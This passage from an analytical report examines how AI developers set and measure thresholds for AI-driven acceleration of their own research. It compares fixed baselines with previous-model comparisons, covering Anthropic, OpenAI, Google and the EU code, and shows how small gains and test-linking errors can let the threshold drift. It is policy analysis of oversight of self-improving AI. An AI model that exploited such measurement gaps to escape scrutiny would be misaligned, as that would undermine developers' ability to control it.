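If the job is dated, the model crosses the threshold at the last step. If it is undated, the model is still far from the threshold and will stay below it for as long as people find work that AI cannot do. The dated job also misses some progress, because its count stays at eight while AI learns six more tasks. A developer that uses a replacement rule should therefore publish the share of the work that AI does in both the old job and the present one, well before either share reaches 100%.

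Anthropic's present test sets no date for its baseline either, but the baseline cannot keep moving indefinitely. If AI could do everything that the company's scientists and engineers do, they would have no research work left to move to, and the old and new descriptions of the job would give the same answer. The moving baseline therefore delays the crossing of the threshold but cannot prevent it. Most of the acceleration may happen during that delay, however, which leaves Anthropic heavily dependent on its test for a doubled rate.

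### OpenAI's research intern and its High rating

On 6 September 2026, three days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. It defines this as an AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" when a person directs it, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the September deadline a year earlier. The intern is a company goal, not a level in the safety framework, so reaching it triggers no safeguards. The announcement is also consistent with Astra's rating, since an intern contributes less than a mid-career engineer.

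The claim is narrower than the job title suggests. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. If agents still fail at most tasks lasting a working day, saying they "can carry out" a task of several days must mean that they sometimes succeed, or that they succeed with help. The results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A system with this record has not automated an intern's job, even though a human intern with the same record might be useful under supervision.

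The improvement itself is uncertain. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that some of the rise in the success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If they learn to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the rate goes up without any improvement in the model. In September OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, but as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out, this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

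OpenAI's rating changed less than eleven weeks after the Astra card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement, and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. An unreleased model may have met the threshold earlier, since the finding is limited to externally released models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) separates the tests that OpenAI used to assess High from others that it ran for information. The poll of 28 researchers is consistent with the rating, but Infobae presents it as part of OpenAI's research report, not as a reason for the decision.

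A High rating makes sense under a rule about assistance, even though OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of their longer tasks. A researcher can start several agents and keep only the successful results, and if checking is quick, these may be worth more than a full-time engineer. Under a rule that required AI to replace the engineer fully, the same success rates would be strong evidence that OpenAI had not crossed the threshold.

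The new rating requires OpenAI to apply its High security standard, but only a Critical rating would require it to halt development. The company had already encrypted its stored copies of Astra and restricted access to them because the model could carry out cyberattacks, so the rating probably changed little in practice at first.

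## Judging a new model against the last assessed one

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. A company that releases models this often can't run a months-long study of its rate of progress for each one, so it starts by comparing the new model with the last one it assessed. The comparison can determine whether the company must do a new assessment. It can also support an argument that the new model is below a threshold because it is weaker, or only slightly stronger, than a model the company has already found to be below it.

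Neither use changes the threshold, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't define their acceleration thresholds relative to the previous model. But the comparison still affects how soon and how thoroughly a company looks for acceleration.

### When a new assessment is due

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey set out when or how often the developer evaluates its models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model's results on risk-related tests showed at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way. The policy also required one once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other post-training methods had accumulated.

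At the historical pace, both conditions required an assessment about twice a year. With training compute and algorithms together growing about 12x a year, effective compute would quadruple in a little under seven months. If that growth ran at double speed, quadrupling would take about three and a half months, and assessments would automatically become more frequent. The six-month condition would stay the same, because Anthropic had no measure of post-training gains and used elapsed time instead.

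The July 2026 policy contains no such multiple. Anthropic must publish an analysis outside its regular schedule when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one if it judges that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the publicly analysed models. In that case, it has 30 days from the day it reaches that judgment, not from the day its staff start using the model.

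Each analysis of a new strongest model raises the score at which the next analysis is required. Suppose a company's strongest analysed model scores 100 on a capability index, and the company treats a ten-point gain as significant, so a model scoring 110 would require an analysis. If the company then releases a model that scores 108 and voluntarily publishes an analysis of it, the next analysis isn't required until a model scores 118. A model scoring 112 would no longer require one.

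This does no harm if the voluntary analysis was thorough, since the company has examined the extra eight points. But Anthropic's rule counts an analysis in a Risk Report, a system card or any other public document, and it sets no minimum depth. A short analysis that relies on the previous analysis raises the baseline as much as a full investigation would.

A company can avoid the moving bar by keeping one named model as the reference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats a commitment to publish reports on sabotage risk for "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It would apply to the tenth successor of Opus 4.5 as much as to the first. The word "frontier" presumably exempts smaller models that also beat Opus 4.5. Anthropic first left the word out of the card, then added it a few days later to match the original commitment.

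Google limits the problem differently, by fully assessing each new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It therefore compares a model with an earlier version mostly for updates built on the same foundational training run. Even after a material gain, Google calls for a new full assessment only if the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. Google's example is a version that reaches a critical level its predecessor had not. This is partly circular, because Google would normally learn that from the full assessment. Lighter versions of its early warning tests could show whether a version had reached the level, but Google says only that it may run them.

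OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed,
- it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or
- the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

For models covered by EU law, OpenAI's triggers also include a material increase in risk from how people use the model or how OpenAI builds it into its own systems, even if the model itself is no stronger. This may be the most useful trigger for acceleration, because a company can speed up its research considerably by giving its agents more work, without training a new model.

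### From Mythos 5 to Sonnet 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 contains a very clear example of the comparison used as an argument. Sonnet models are cheaper and generally less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models, and Claude Mythos 5 defined the limit of the company's capabilities at the time. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, because Anthropic had not observed a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, and the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff, especially the senior ones.
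2. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research.
3. Both conclusions about Mythos 5 therefore apply to Sonnet 5.

Anthropic says the earlier analysis "bounds the case for Sonnet 5". The company did not survey its staff about the new model or calculate the model's score on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The table shows the tests it did report.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Highest mark, in human effort |
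|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of low-level code | 284.52x | 371.75x | 430.93x | 300x = 40 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.80 | 4.78 | 4.51 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speed-up of language-model training | 26.49x | 50.67x | 69.61x | Above 4x = 4–8 hours |
| Control of a simulated four-legged robot | 19.94 | 24.73 | 29.55 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 76.1% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 90% = 40 hours |

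Mythos 5 exceeds the highest mark on four of the five tests, so these marks can no longer show that a frontier model is below the threshold. The scores can still rank models, and they provide some direct evidence about Sonnet 5, which missed the 40-hour mark on all three tests that have one.

Opus 5 was a harder case because it had no such gap below Mythos 5. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model's AI research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5 and cleared it on the same two grounds. It also reported the trajectory of its capability index and internal measures of acceleration, rather than relying on the earlier analysis alone. That was the right choice, since a model that equals the strongest one so far could be the first to cross the threshold.

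### The European test for a similar model

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has stricter conditions for this kind of argument. The code lets a developer treat a model as similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model", judging each risk separately. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the code's full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

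The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

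The developer must allow a margin of safety for measurement error and missing information. Anthropic's trigger requires much less, since a model can be stronger than every earlier one without being "significantly" stronger. Sonnet 5 would easily pass the benchmark condition against Mythos 5. Opus 5 might not pass it for biological risk, because it beat Mythos 5 on some of the automated biology tests.

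The code does not contain an acceleration threshold. OpenAI deals with AI self-improvement under the code's category of loss of control, so the provision could still affect how often the company re-examines that risk. But the provision fits acceleration imperfectly, because a lower benchmark score is a poor measure of how much a model speeds up research if the company runs ten times as many copies of it.

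### The case for comparing neighbours

Comparing two successive models avoids several sources of error. If a test overstates every model's ability by 30%, both models will reach a fixed pass mark too early, but the ratio between their scores will be correct. The same staff can also use both models on the same work in the same month. An engineer can probably say whether this month's model fixes more bugs than last month's. Estimating how productive that engineer would be without any AI is much harder, and METR warned that people struggle with this kind of question.

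A comparison also shows differences that a pass mark does not. Mythos 5's speed-up in language-model training was about 37% greater than Opus 4.7's, but the two models get the same result against the 4x mark.

Comparing a new model with the last assessed one also saves staff time. Anthropic needed only automated tests to place Sonnet 5 below Mythos 5 in AI research. Repeating the staff survey for a clearly weaker model would have taken researchers' time and probably changed nothing. A company with limited staff for safety assessments should have them spend most of their time on the models most likely to cross a threshold.

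Comparing a new model with the last assessed one remains useful after a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Every stronger model will also be over the threshold, whether it is slightly or vastly more capable. A comparison shows how much more capable the new model is than the one for which the company designed its safeguards.

Comparison with the previous model can also justify safeguards. Anthropic could not confidently say whether Sonnet 5 could help people with basic training make biological weapons. It applied the stronger protections anyway, because Sonnet 5 was broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which it already treated as having that ability. If Sonnet 4.6 warrants the protections, a more capable model does too, however small the difference. If Anthropic was wrong about Sonnet 4.6, it erred on the side of caution. OpenAI could use the same reasoning to rate a stronger successor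 to GPT-6.2 Astra as High without repeating every test.

### How much room the earlier clearance left

Using a comparison to clear a model is riskier. The argument works only if:

highest plausible level of the cleared model + largest plausible gain < threshold

Suppose the threshold is at 100 points and the company puts the cleared model at 85, give or take 10. A new model at most four points stronger would be at 99 at most, so the argument holds. If the company instead puts the cleared model at 92, with the same uncertainty, that model may already be over the threshold, and so may an equally strong new one. For a weaker model such as Sonnet 5, the argument is at least as good as the original clearance.

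Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, quantified this room by requiring a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the tested model and the threshold. If a model only just satisfied the buffer, a successor with just under four times its effective compute would still have been below the threshold by a factor of about 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). The calculation leaves out post-training gains and assumes that effective compute tracks the dangerous ability, but it shows why a small gain was acceptable.

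Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to say precisely how large it should be. Models still had to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold. If a model was only just below it, the official responsible for the policy could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

Google keeps a buffer without stating its size. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly before its critical levels, to allow for progress before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust these thresholds. It may also update a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original threshold was set too low, but after several such updates an outsider could not tell how much of the buffer was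 left.

It can be difficult to tell how far a cleared model is from the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Anthropic concluded from this that Opus 4.6 and all of the company's less capable models posed very little risk of automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted. Even unanimous agreement in a random sample of 16 would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. The survey may well have given the right answer, but it could not show how far Opus 4.6 was from the threshold.

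The clearance of Mythos 5 also looks less secure in hindsight, because METR later judged that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. If Mythos 5 was over the threshold in June, Sonnet 5 could still have been under it, but Anthropic would have to show that by assessing Sonnet 5 directly rather than by comparing it with Mythos 5.

Acceleration creates a further difficulty that biological weapons do not, because research can speed up after an assessment without a new model, as staff learn to use agents well and give them more to do. Mythos 5 was cleared on two grounds, that it could not replace the research staff and that progress had not doubled. The first is a fact about the model, but the second describes Anthropic's research only up to the date of the assessment and may later stop being true. Only about three weeks separated the assessments of Mythos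 5 and Sonnet 5, so little had probably changed. A developer that cited the second finding six months later would need to measure progress again, even for a weaker model.

A weaker model may cause more acceleration than a stronger one if it is cheap enough to run at much greater scale. Anthropic advertises Sonnet 5 as close to its Opus models in intelligence at a lower price. Automated tests that give each model the same task do not measure the effect of scale.

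### Small gains and the wrong order

The trigger has its own weakness in the word "significantly". Compared with Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 produced a speed-up about 16% greater on low-level code and 37% greater on language-model training, and its forecasting error was about 6% lower. It also passed 15 percentage points more of the complex compiler tests. Assessors could disagree about whether these gains are significant, and they could not settle the question using Anthropic's policy. A threshold set as a number of points on Anthropic's capability index would be easy to dispute, but outsiders could check whether a model had met it. A series of smaller gains could still use up the margin.

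Tests can also rank two models in the wrong order. Anthropic found an example in biology while preparing to release Opus 5. On the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes better. Anthropic then gave each model a longer project, with 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs and dropped the requirement to avoid the similar protein. The other produced no designs and stopped responding for its last eight hours. Anthropic attributes the failures to the model's tendency to verify its own work endlessly.

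Comparing one run with two is a very small experiment, and the models may not rank the same way in AI research as in biology. Still, AI research also involves long projects with many decisions, and Anthropic's AI research tests, like its biology tests, are narrow tasks with an automatic score. In this case the short tests overstated the new model's ability, so relying on them would have led to excessive caution. Short tests could just as easily understate a new model's ability, if it matches its predecessor on short tasks but is much better at running a research project. A developer that clears new models by comparing them with previous ones should therefore include at least one long project among the shared tests.

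### The regular check on absolute risk

Anthropic's policy guards against relying too heavily on comparisons by requiring the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after the company's safeguards, and discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. If Anthropic released five models, each too similar to the last to trigger an off-cycle analysis, it would still have to judge the fifth against the acceleration threshold, not just against the fourth.

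The interval between reports is long for a quantity that may be changing quickly. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its evidence may be seven months old by the time the next report appears. If the acceleration factor doubled every year, it could rise in that time from 1.4, well below Anthropic's threshold, to 2.1, just above it.

An absolute judgment also requires evidence that doesn't depend on a comparison, and such evidence is becoming scarce. According to Webull, Anthropic was less confident in its August 2026 judgment that research had not yet doubled in speed, because its task-based tests had begun to saturate. As such tests become less useful, assessors may be tempted to rely more on ranking models, which still works.

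Comparison with earlier models also helps determine which models a Risk Report covers. Anthropic's policy requires it to cover all its public models, but an internal model only if it judges that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier Risk Report. It must always include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic could therefore leave out an internal model that isn't used this way and seems only slightly riskier than its predecessors, even if its staff use it every day to build the next one.

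## How small steps add up under each baseline

A model that seems only slightly riskier than its predecessors matters more if several such models follow one another. Suppose that each release multiplies a company's rate of progress by some factor *g*, so that a release which makes progress 15% faster has a *g* of 1.15. The acceleration factor after *n* releases is the product of all the steps:

acceleration factor = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ

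A rule with a fixed baseline applies the threshold to this product, while a rule that uses the previous model as its baseline would apply it to each *g* separately. The same arithmetic applies when a developer decides whether a new model differs enough from an earlier one to need a new assessment.

### Eight releases of 15% each

Suppose the threshold is 2x and eight releases each make progress 15% faster. The last column of the table shows a compromise, in which the company compares each model with the last one it fully assessed and does another full assessment once the gain reaches 1.5x.

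| Release | Against the fixed baseline | Against the previous model | Against the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15x | 1.15x | 1.15x |
| 2 | 1.32x | 1.15x | 1.32x |
| 3 | 1.52x | 1.15x | 1.52x, new assessment |
| 4 | 1.75x | 1.15x | 1.15x |
| 5 | 2.01x, threshold met | 1.15x | 1.32x |
| 6 | 2.31x | 1.15x | 1.52x, new assessment |
| 7 | 2.66x | 1.15x | 1.15x |
| 8 | 3.06x | 1.15x | 1.32x |

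The fixed rule fires at the fifth release. The previous-model rule still has not fired after eight releases, when progress is three times as fast as at the start. It never will if the steps stay the same size. With smaller steps, the fixed rule still fires, but later. The number of releases it needs is ln(threshold) ÷ ln(g), rounded up, where g is the growth factor per release (1.10 for a 10% step). That gives eight releases for steps of 10% and fifteen for steps of 5%.

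The steps might add instead of multiplying. If each release contributes 15% of the *original* pace, the fixed rule fires at the seventh release, when the pace reaches 2.05x the original. The comparison with the previous model is even more misleading in this case, because each contribution is a smaller share of a growing total. The seventh release would appear to speed up progress by only 8%, and an assessor could conclude that the acceleration was fading.

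Two papers describe the same problem for AI risk in general. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers count the most dangerous existing models as part of the baseline, each new model may seem incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this concern especially to models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw them. It calls comparing such a release with the developer's previous one "a slippery slope". Acceleration is also hard to reverse. A company can switch off a model that has sped up its research, but it will still have the results, and probably a successor built with them.

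### How often a company releases models

Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles in a year. It could get there with one release of 2x, four of 1.19x or twelve of 1.06x. A rule that uses a fixed historical baseline gives the same result in all three cases at the end of the year. If the company instead assesses a model only when it gains at least 1.15x over the previous one, it will assess every model on the yearly and quarterly schedules and none on the monthly one. A company could follow the monthly schedule without trying to avoid scrutiny, since developers have good commercial reasons to ship small updates often.

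Small steps are also hard to measure. If each comparison has a standard error of 5%, a true gain of 6% will be statistically significant only about one time in five. The company could honestly report "no significant change" in most months of a year in which its rate of progress doubled. A direct comparison of the year's first and last models, with the same standard error, would clearly show the doubling.

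The compromise in the table is much less sensitive to the release schedule, because gains accumulate until they reach the trigger. With a doubling every year and a 1.5x trigger, the company would reassess in the ninth month if it released models quarterly and in the eighth if it released them monthly.

A measured rate of progress includes gains that arrive without a new model, but multiplying the test results for each model leaves them out. A company that estimates total acceleration this second way will therefore underestimate it whenever its use of AI is growing.

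### Comparing with the last full assessment

Whether the compromise prevents drift depends on whether each new assessment measures change from the starting point or only from the last assessment. In the table, the company carries out an assessment at the third release, which is 1.52x as fast as the starting point and so below the threshold of two. It carries out another at the sixth. If it measures only the change since the third release, it again finds 1.52x and clears the model, although the total is 2.31x. The ninth release would pass in the same way at a total of 3.52x, so the company would have done three full assessments without finding that it had crossed the threshold.

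If the assessment at the sixth release instead measures the total against the original baseline, the company discovers the crossing one release late. The delay could be longer with other numbers. A model that the company clears at 1.99x can have successors of up to almost 3x before the 1.5x trigger requires another look. In general:

highest speed-up without a new assessment = threshold × trigger

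The company can close this gap by strengthening its safeguards whenever a full assessment finds more than 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33x. No later model can then pass 2x without first triggering an assessment. In the table, the company would act at the third release, two releases before the threshold. It has to act this early because it assesses only some models. With a smaller trigger of 1.2x, it could wait until an assessment found 1.67x, but it would have to assess every second release.

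### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers call their version of this problem "bio-creep". When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a company runs a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an approved one. If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next trial, small losses could add up until regulators approve a drug that does almost nothing. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, in which each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's effect. When a drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, ineffective drugs gained approval in no more than 6% of the simulated series. The figure rose to as much as 16.3% when the share of patients who responded to any of the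 drugs fell steadily, and to 23% in one setting where new drugs also tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard. Overestimating the first drug's effect made such approvals more likely. The risk in real trials may be higher than in the constant case, since *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study, concludes that the choice of margin does not prevent an average decline in treatment effects. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends tying the permitted loss partly to the original placebo trials, which amounts to a fixed baseline. The analogy with AI is imperfect, and it probably makes comparison with the previous model look safer than it is. A new drug may be better or worse than the last, so gains and losses partly cancel, whereas developers intend nearly every flagship model to be stronger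 than the one before.

### When the reference rate moves with the calendar

A baseline can move even if a company never compares two models. Suppose a rule compares this year's rate of progress with last year's, and the rate doubles every two years. The result is always 2^(1/2), or 1.41x. After six years progress is eight times as fast as at the start, and the rule still gives 1.41x. A fixed baseline from the first year would have shown 2x after two years. For a rate that grows steadily, the general formula is:

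measured factor = 2^(gap between the two dates ÷ time the rate takes to double)

A rule with a one-year gap and a threshold of two is triggered only if the rate of progress doubles within a year. It detects a sudden jump but not a long, steady acceleration.

A longer moving window helps at first. If Anthropic's 2024 rule had used the most recent six years instead of 2018 to 2024, and the rate had started to double every two years after a long flat period, the measured factor would have reached two after about 2.8 years. That is about ten months later than with a fixed baseline. The factor would then have levelled off at about 2.4, however long the acceleration continued.

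The moving window also drops older years from the baseline. If progress settled at eight times its original pace, the slower years would all leave the window within six years, and the measured factor would fall back to one. The company could then declare that it was no longer over the threshold and relax its safeguards, even though its models were still improving eight times as fast as when it wrote the rule.

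### Joining old tests to new ones

A fixed baseline avoids these problems only if the company can measure current and past progress on the same scale. AI tests saturate too soon for that, and old models solve almost nothing in the harder tests that replace them. To connect an old test to a new one, the company runs some models on both and uses their scores to convert one scale into the other. Over several years it may need a chain of these conversions, and an error in any of them makes current progress look faster or slower than it is.

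Random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction compound:

random error after *n* links ≈ error per link × √n

bias after *n* links = (1 + bias per link)ⁿ − 1

With nine links, independent errors of 5% at each link produce a total error of about 15%, but a bias of only 3% in the same direction at each link produces about 30%. With that bias, a rule with a threshold of two fires when the true factor is about 1.5 if the bias exaggerates progress, or about 2.6 if it understates progress.

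Educational testing has the same difficulty, because examiners must keep each year's scores comparable with earlier ones. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, showed that the error accumulated over a chain of these adjustments can become appreciable compared with the test's ordinary measurement error. Kim, Kim and Moses (2020), in *Impact of Degrees of Postsmoothing on Long-Term Equated Scale Score Accuracy*, simulated chains of one to eleven links using data from a large testing programme. Most of the error was random, but the total grew roughly linearly with the number of links, so the square-root formula may underestimate the error in long chains. They note that testing programmes often start a new scale after several years, but an AI developer can't do that without giving up the fixed baseline.

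METR's time-horizon tests show how much a single link can matter. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, GPT-5's horizon went from about 16 times that of the more heavily revised GPT-4 version to about 59 times, although the models themselves had not changed. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, and most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide.

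The revision also changed the estimated rate of progress. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. A developer that took its baseline from the old tasks and its current rate from the new ones would find an acceleration factor of about 1.26 even if progress had not accelerated. METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models, which may explain part of the difference. The doubling time for the trend back to 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, some of which it could no longer run with its current tools.

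The developer could try to correct for this by converting one scale into the other. Costa (2026) attempted such a conversion in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, using seven models that METR had measured on both sets of tasks. A doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones, but the uncertainty was large. The stretch on a logarithmic scale could be anywhere between 2% and 39%. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 models with results on both tests, so a bias of 3% per link would almost certainly go unnoticed.

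Some errors do consistently bias results in one direction. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had tended to lower the measured time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones (METR, 2026). The correction cut recent models' results by up to 20% and affected older models less, so the mistake had exaggerated growth over time. METR also suspects that its longest tasks take less time on average than recorded. When time estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest will include many whose times are too high, which inflates the time horizons of models that can solve them. By one very uncertain estimate, correcting for this would lower the estimated time horizons of the strongest models by about 30%.

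Shorter chains would reduce these errors. In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg found that linking two tests directly always gave the smallest errors and the longest chain gave the largest. AI developers have an advantage over schools because they can keep an old model and test it again years later. A developer that wants a fixed baseline should archive the models from its reference period and the software needed to run them, and it should include enough easy tasks in each new test for those models to get a meaningful score.

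Comparison with the previous model needs at most one link between tests, and often none, because both models can take the same test. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* makes the related point that a difference in risk is usually easier to measure than the total. This advantage disappears when a company wants to know the total acceleration, because it then has to multiply its comparisons together. Nine comparisons with independent errors of 5% again give an error of about 15%.

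Even with these errors, the previous model is not a better baseline for a threshold. If nine releases each speed up progress by 1.15x over the one before, the total speedup is about 3.5x. A comparison with a fixed baseline that understated this by 30% would still show about 2.5x, well above the threshold of two, while a comparison with the previous model would show 1.15x. Measurement error matters most when the true speedup is close to two. In that case, the developer should publish a range and treat the threshold as met if a substantial part of the range is above two.

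### After the threshold, and after a rewrite

A rule with a fixed baseline and one threshold triggers only once. If each release speeds up progress by 15% over the previous one, progress crosses a 2x threshold at the fifth release. The rule's result is still the same at the twentieth, when progress is more than 16 times as fast as at the start. Safeguards that were enough at 2x may be far too weak by then. A developer could set further thresholds at 4x and 8x, which progress would reach at the tenth and fifteenth releases in this example, or keep publishing the acceleration factor after the first crossing.

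Editing the rule can also cause drift. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, cites Google's acceleration level as one example. An earlier version covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, and a later one covers only a model that "has been used" that way. The study also notes that Anthropic announced a new reporting schedule without mentioning the end of the fourfold compute trigger.

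Each edit to a threshold may look small compared with the previous version, just as each model looks only slightly stronger than the last. But if three edits each raised the effective threshold by 10%, a threshold of 2x would become about 2.7x, and readers who compared only consecutive versions would see three minor changes. A developer can prevent this by also comparing every new version with the first, and by reporting what its current measurements would mean under the original wording.

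The table sets out how each source of error affects the two baselines.

| Source of error | Effect on a fixed baseline | Effect on previous-model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Many small gains | None, because the rule counts their product | Total can grow without limit while each step looks minor |
| More frequent releases | None | Each step shrinks and may fall below the trigger |
| Random error in test links | Grows with the length of the chain | Small for one comparison, but grows if the company multiplies them |
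| Bias in one direction | Compounds with each link | Small for one comparison, but compounds if the company multiplies them |
| Error in the first measurement | Shifts every later result | Can invalidate every later clearance that relies on it |
| Gains without a new release | Included if the company measures the rate of progress | Missed |
| Acceleration after the threshold | Missed unless there are further thresholds | Visible one step at a time |
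| Rewording of the rule | Can raise or lower the threshold | Can change which gains count as significant |

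## Progress without AI as the baseline

On 8 July 2026 Anthropic added a second no-AI baseline to its acceleration threshold. Since April it had compared the pace of progress only with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. To meet the threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without such help.

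### The rule part by part

Anthropic considers progress to have accelerated dramatically when three conditions hold:

- It observes or expects AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at twice both no-AI rates.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Because progress has to double both rates, only the higher one matters:

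current or expected rate ≥ 2 × the higher of the two no-AI rates

In the policy's example, doubling a baseline of 9x a year gives a threshold of 81x a year. Suppose 9x is the fastest growth Anthropic has seen without AI. If it thinks it would manage only 5x today without AI, the threshold stays at 81x. If it thinks it would manage 12x because it now has more staff and computers, the threshold rises to 144x.

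The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

The historical rate must cover at least three model generations, which stops one unusually good release from setting the baseline. Anthropic doesn't define a generation, and it released Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 less than a month apart. Choosing the fastest period also tends to exaggerate the usual pace, because that period probably looks fastest partly due to measurement error. If Anthropic had six separate periods with the same true rate, and measured each with a standard error of 15%, the fastest would on average look about 19% faster than it was. A threshold of twice the measured rate would then be about 2.4 times the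 true rate. Longer periods reduce this error.

Once AI contributes significantly to all of the company's research, no new period can qualify as progress without AI, so the historical rate works as a fixed baseline. But the policy gives no dates for the baseline period. In a June 2026 paper, Anthropic showed that the amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code rather than just suggest it. An assessor who ends the no-AI period in 2024 may get a different rate from one who ends it in late 2025, and the policy allows either choice.

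### When AI only keeps progress steady

The new baseline covers a case raised in discussions of the April rule, in which progress is no faster than before but would have been much slower without AI.

Anthropic's effective compute used to grow 9x a year. Suppose the easy improvements run out, so that it would now grow only 3x a year without AI. This is half the old rate of progress, because two years of 3x growth make 9x. If AI doubles the rate, growth returns to 9x a year. The April rule required twice the no-AI rate, or 3 × 3 = 9x, so Anthropic could have crossed the threshold without progressing any faster than before. The July rule requires twice the old rate, or 9 × 9 = 81x.

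Anthropic says in its changelog that this case does not cross the threshold, because other causes may keep slowing research as fast as AI speeds it up. Progress would then most likely stay steady, and Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The position also fits the concern that defences will fall behind, since at the old pace the people building them have as much time as before.

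The most serious objection is that the slowdown may be temporary. Suppose a chip shortage caused it. When the shortage ends, the no-AI rate returns to 1.0, and the same AI doubles it to 2.0. Anthropic would cross its threshold without any improvement in its models, and would immediately need security and monitoring that take a long time to build.

Even a permanent slowdown may not protect the company for long. If the no-AI rate fell by 20% a year while AI's multiplier doubled every year, the overall rate of progress would grow 1.6-fold a year and reach twice the old rate in about a year and a half. It would stay flat only if the no-AI rate halved every year.

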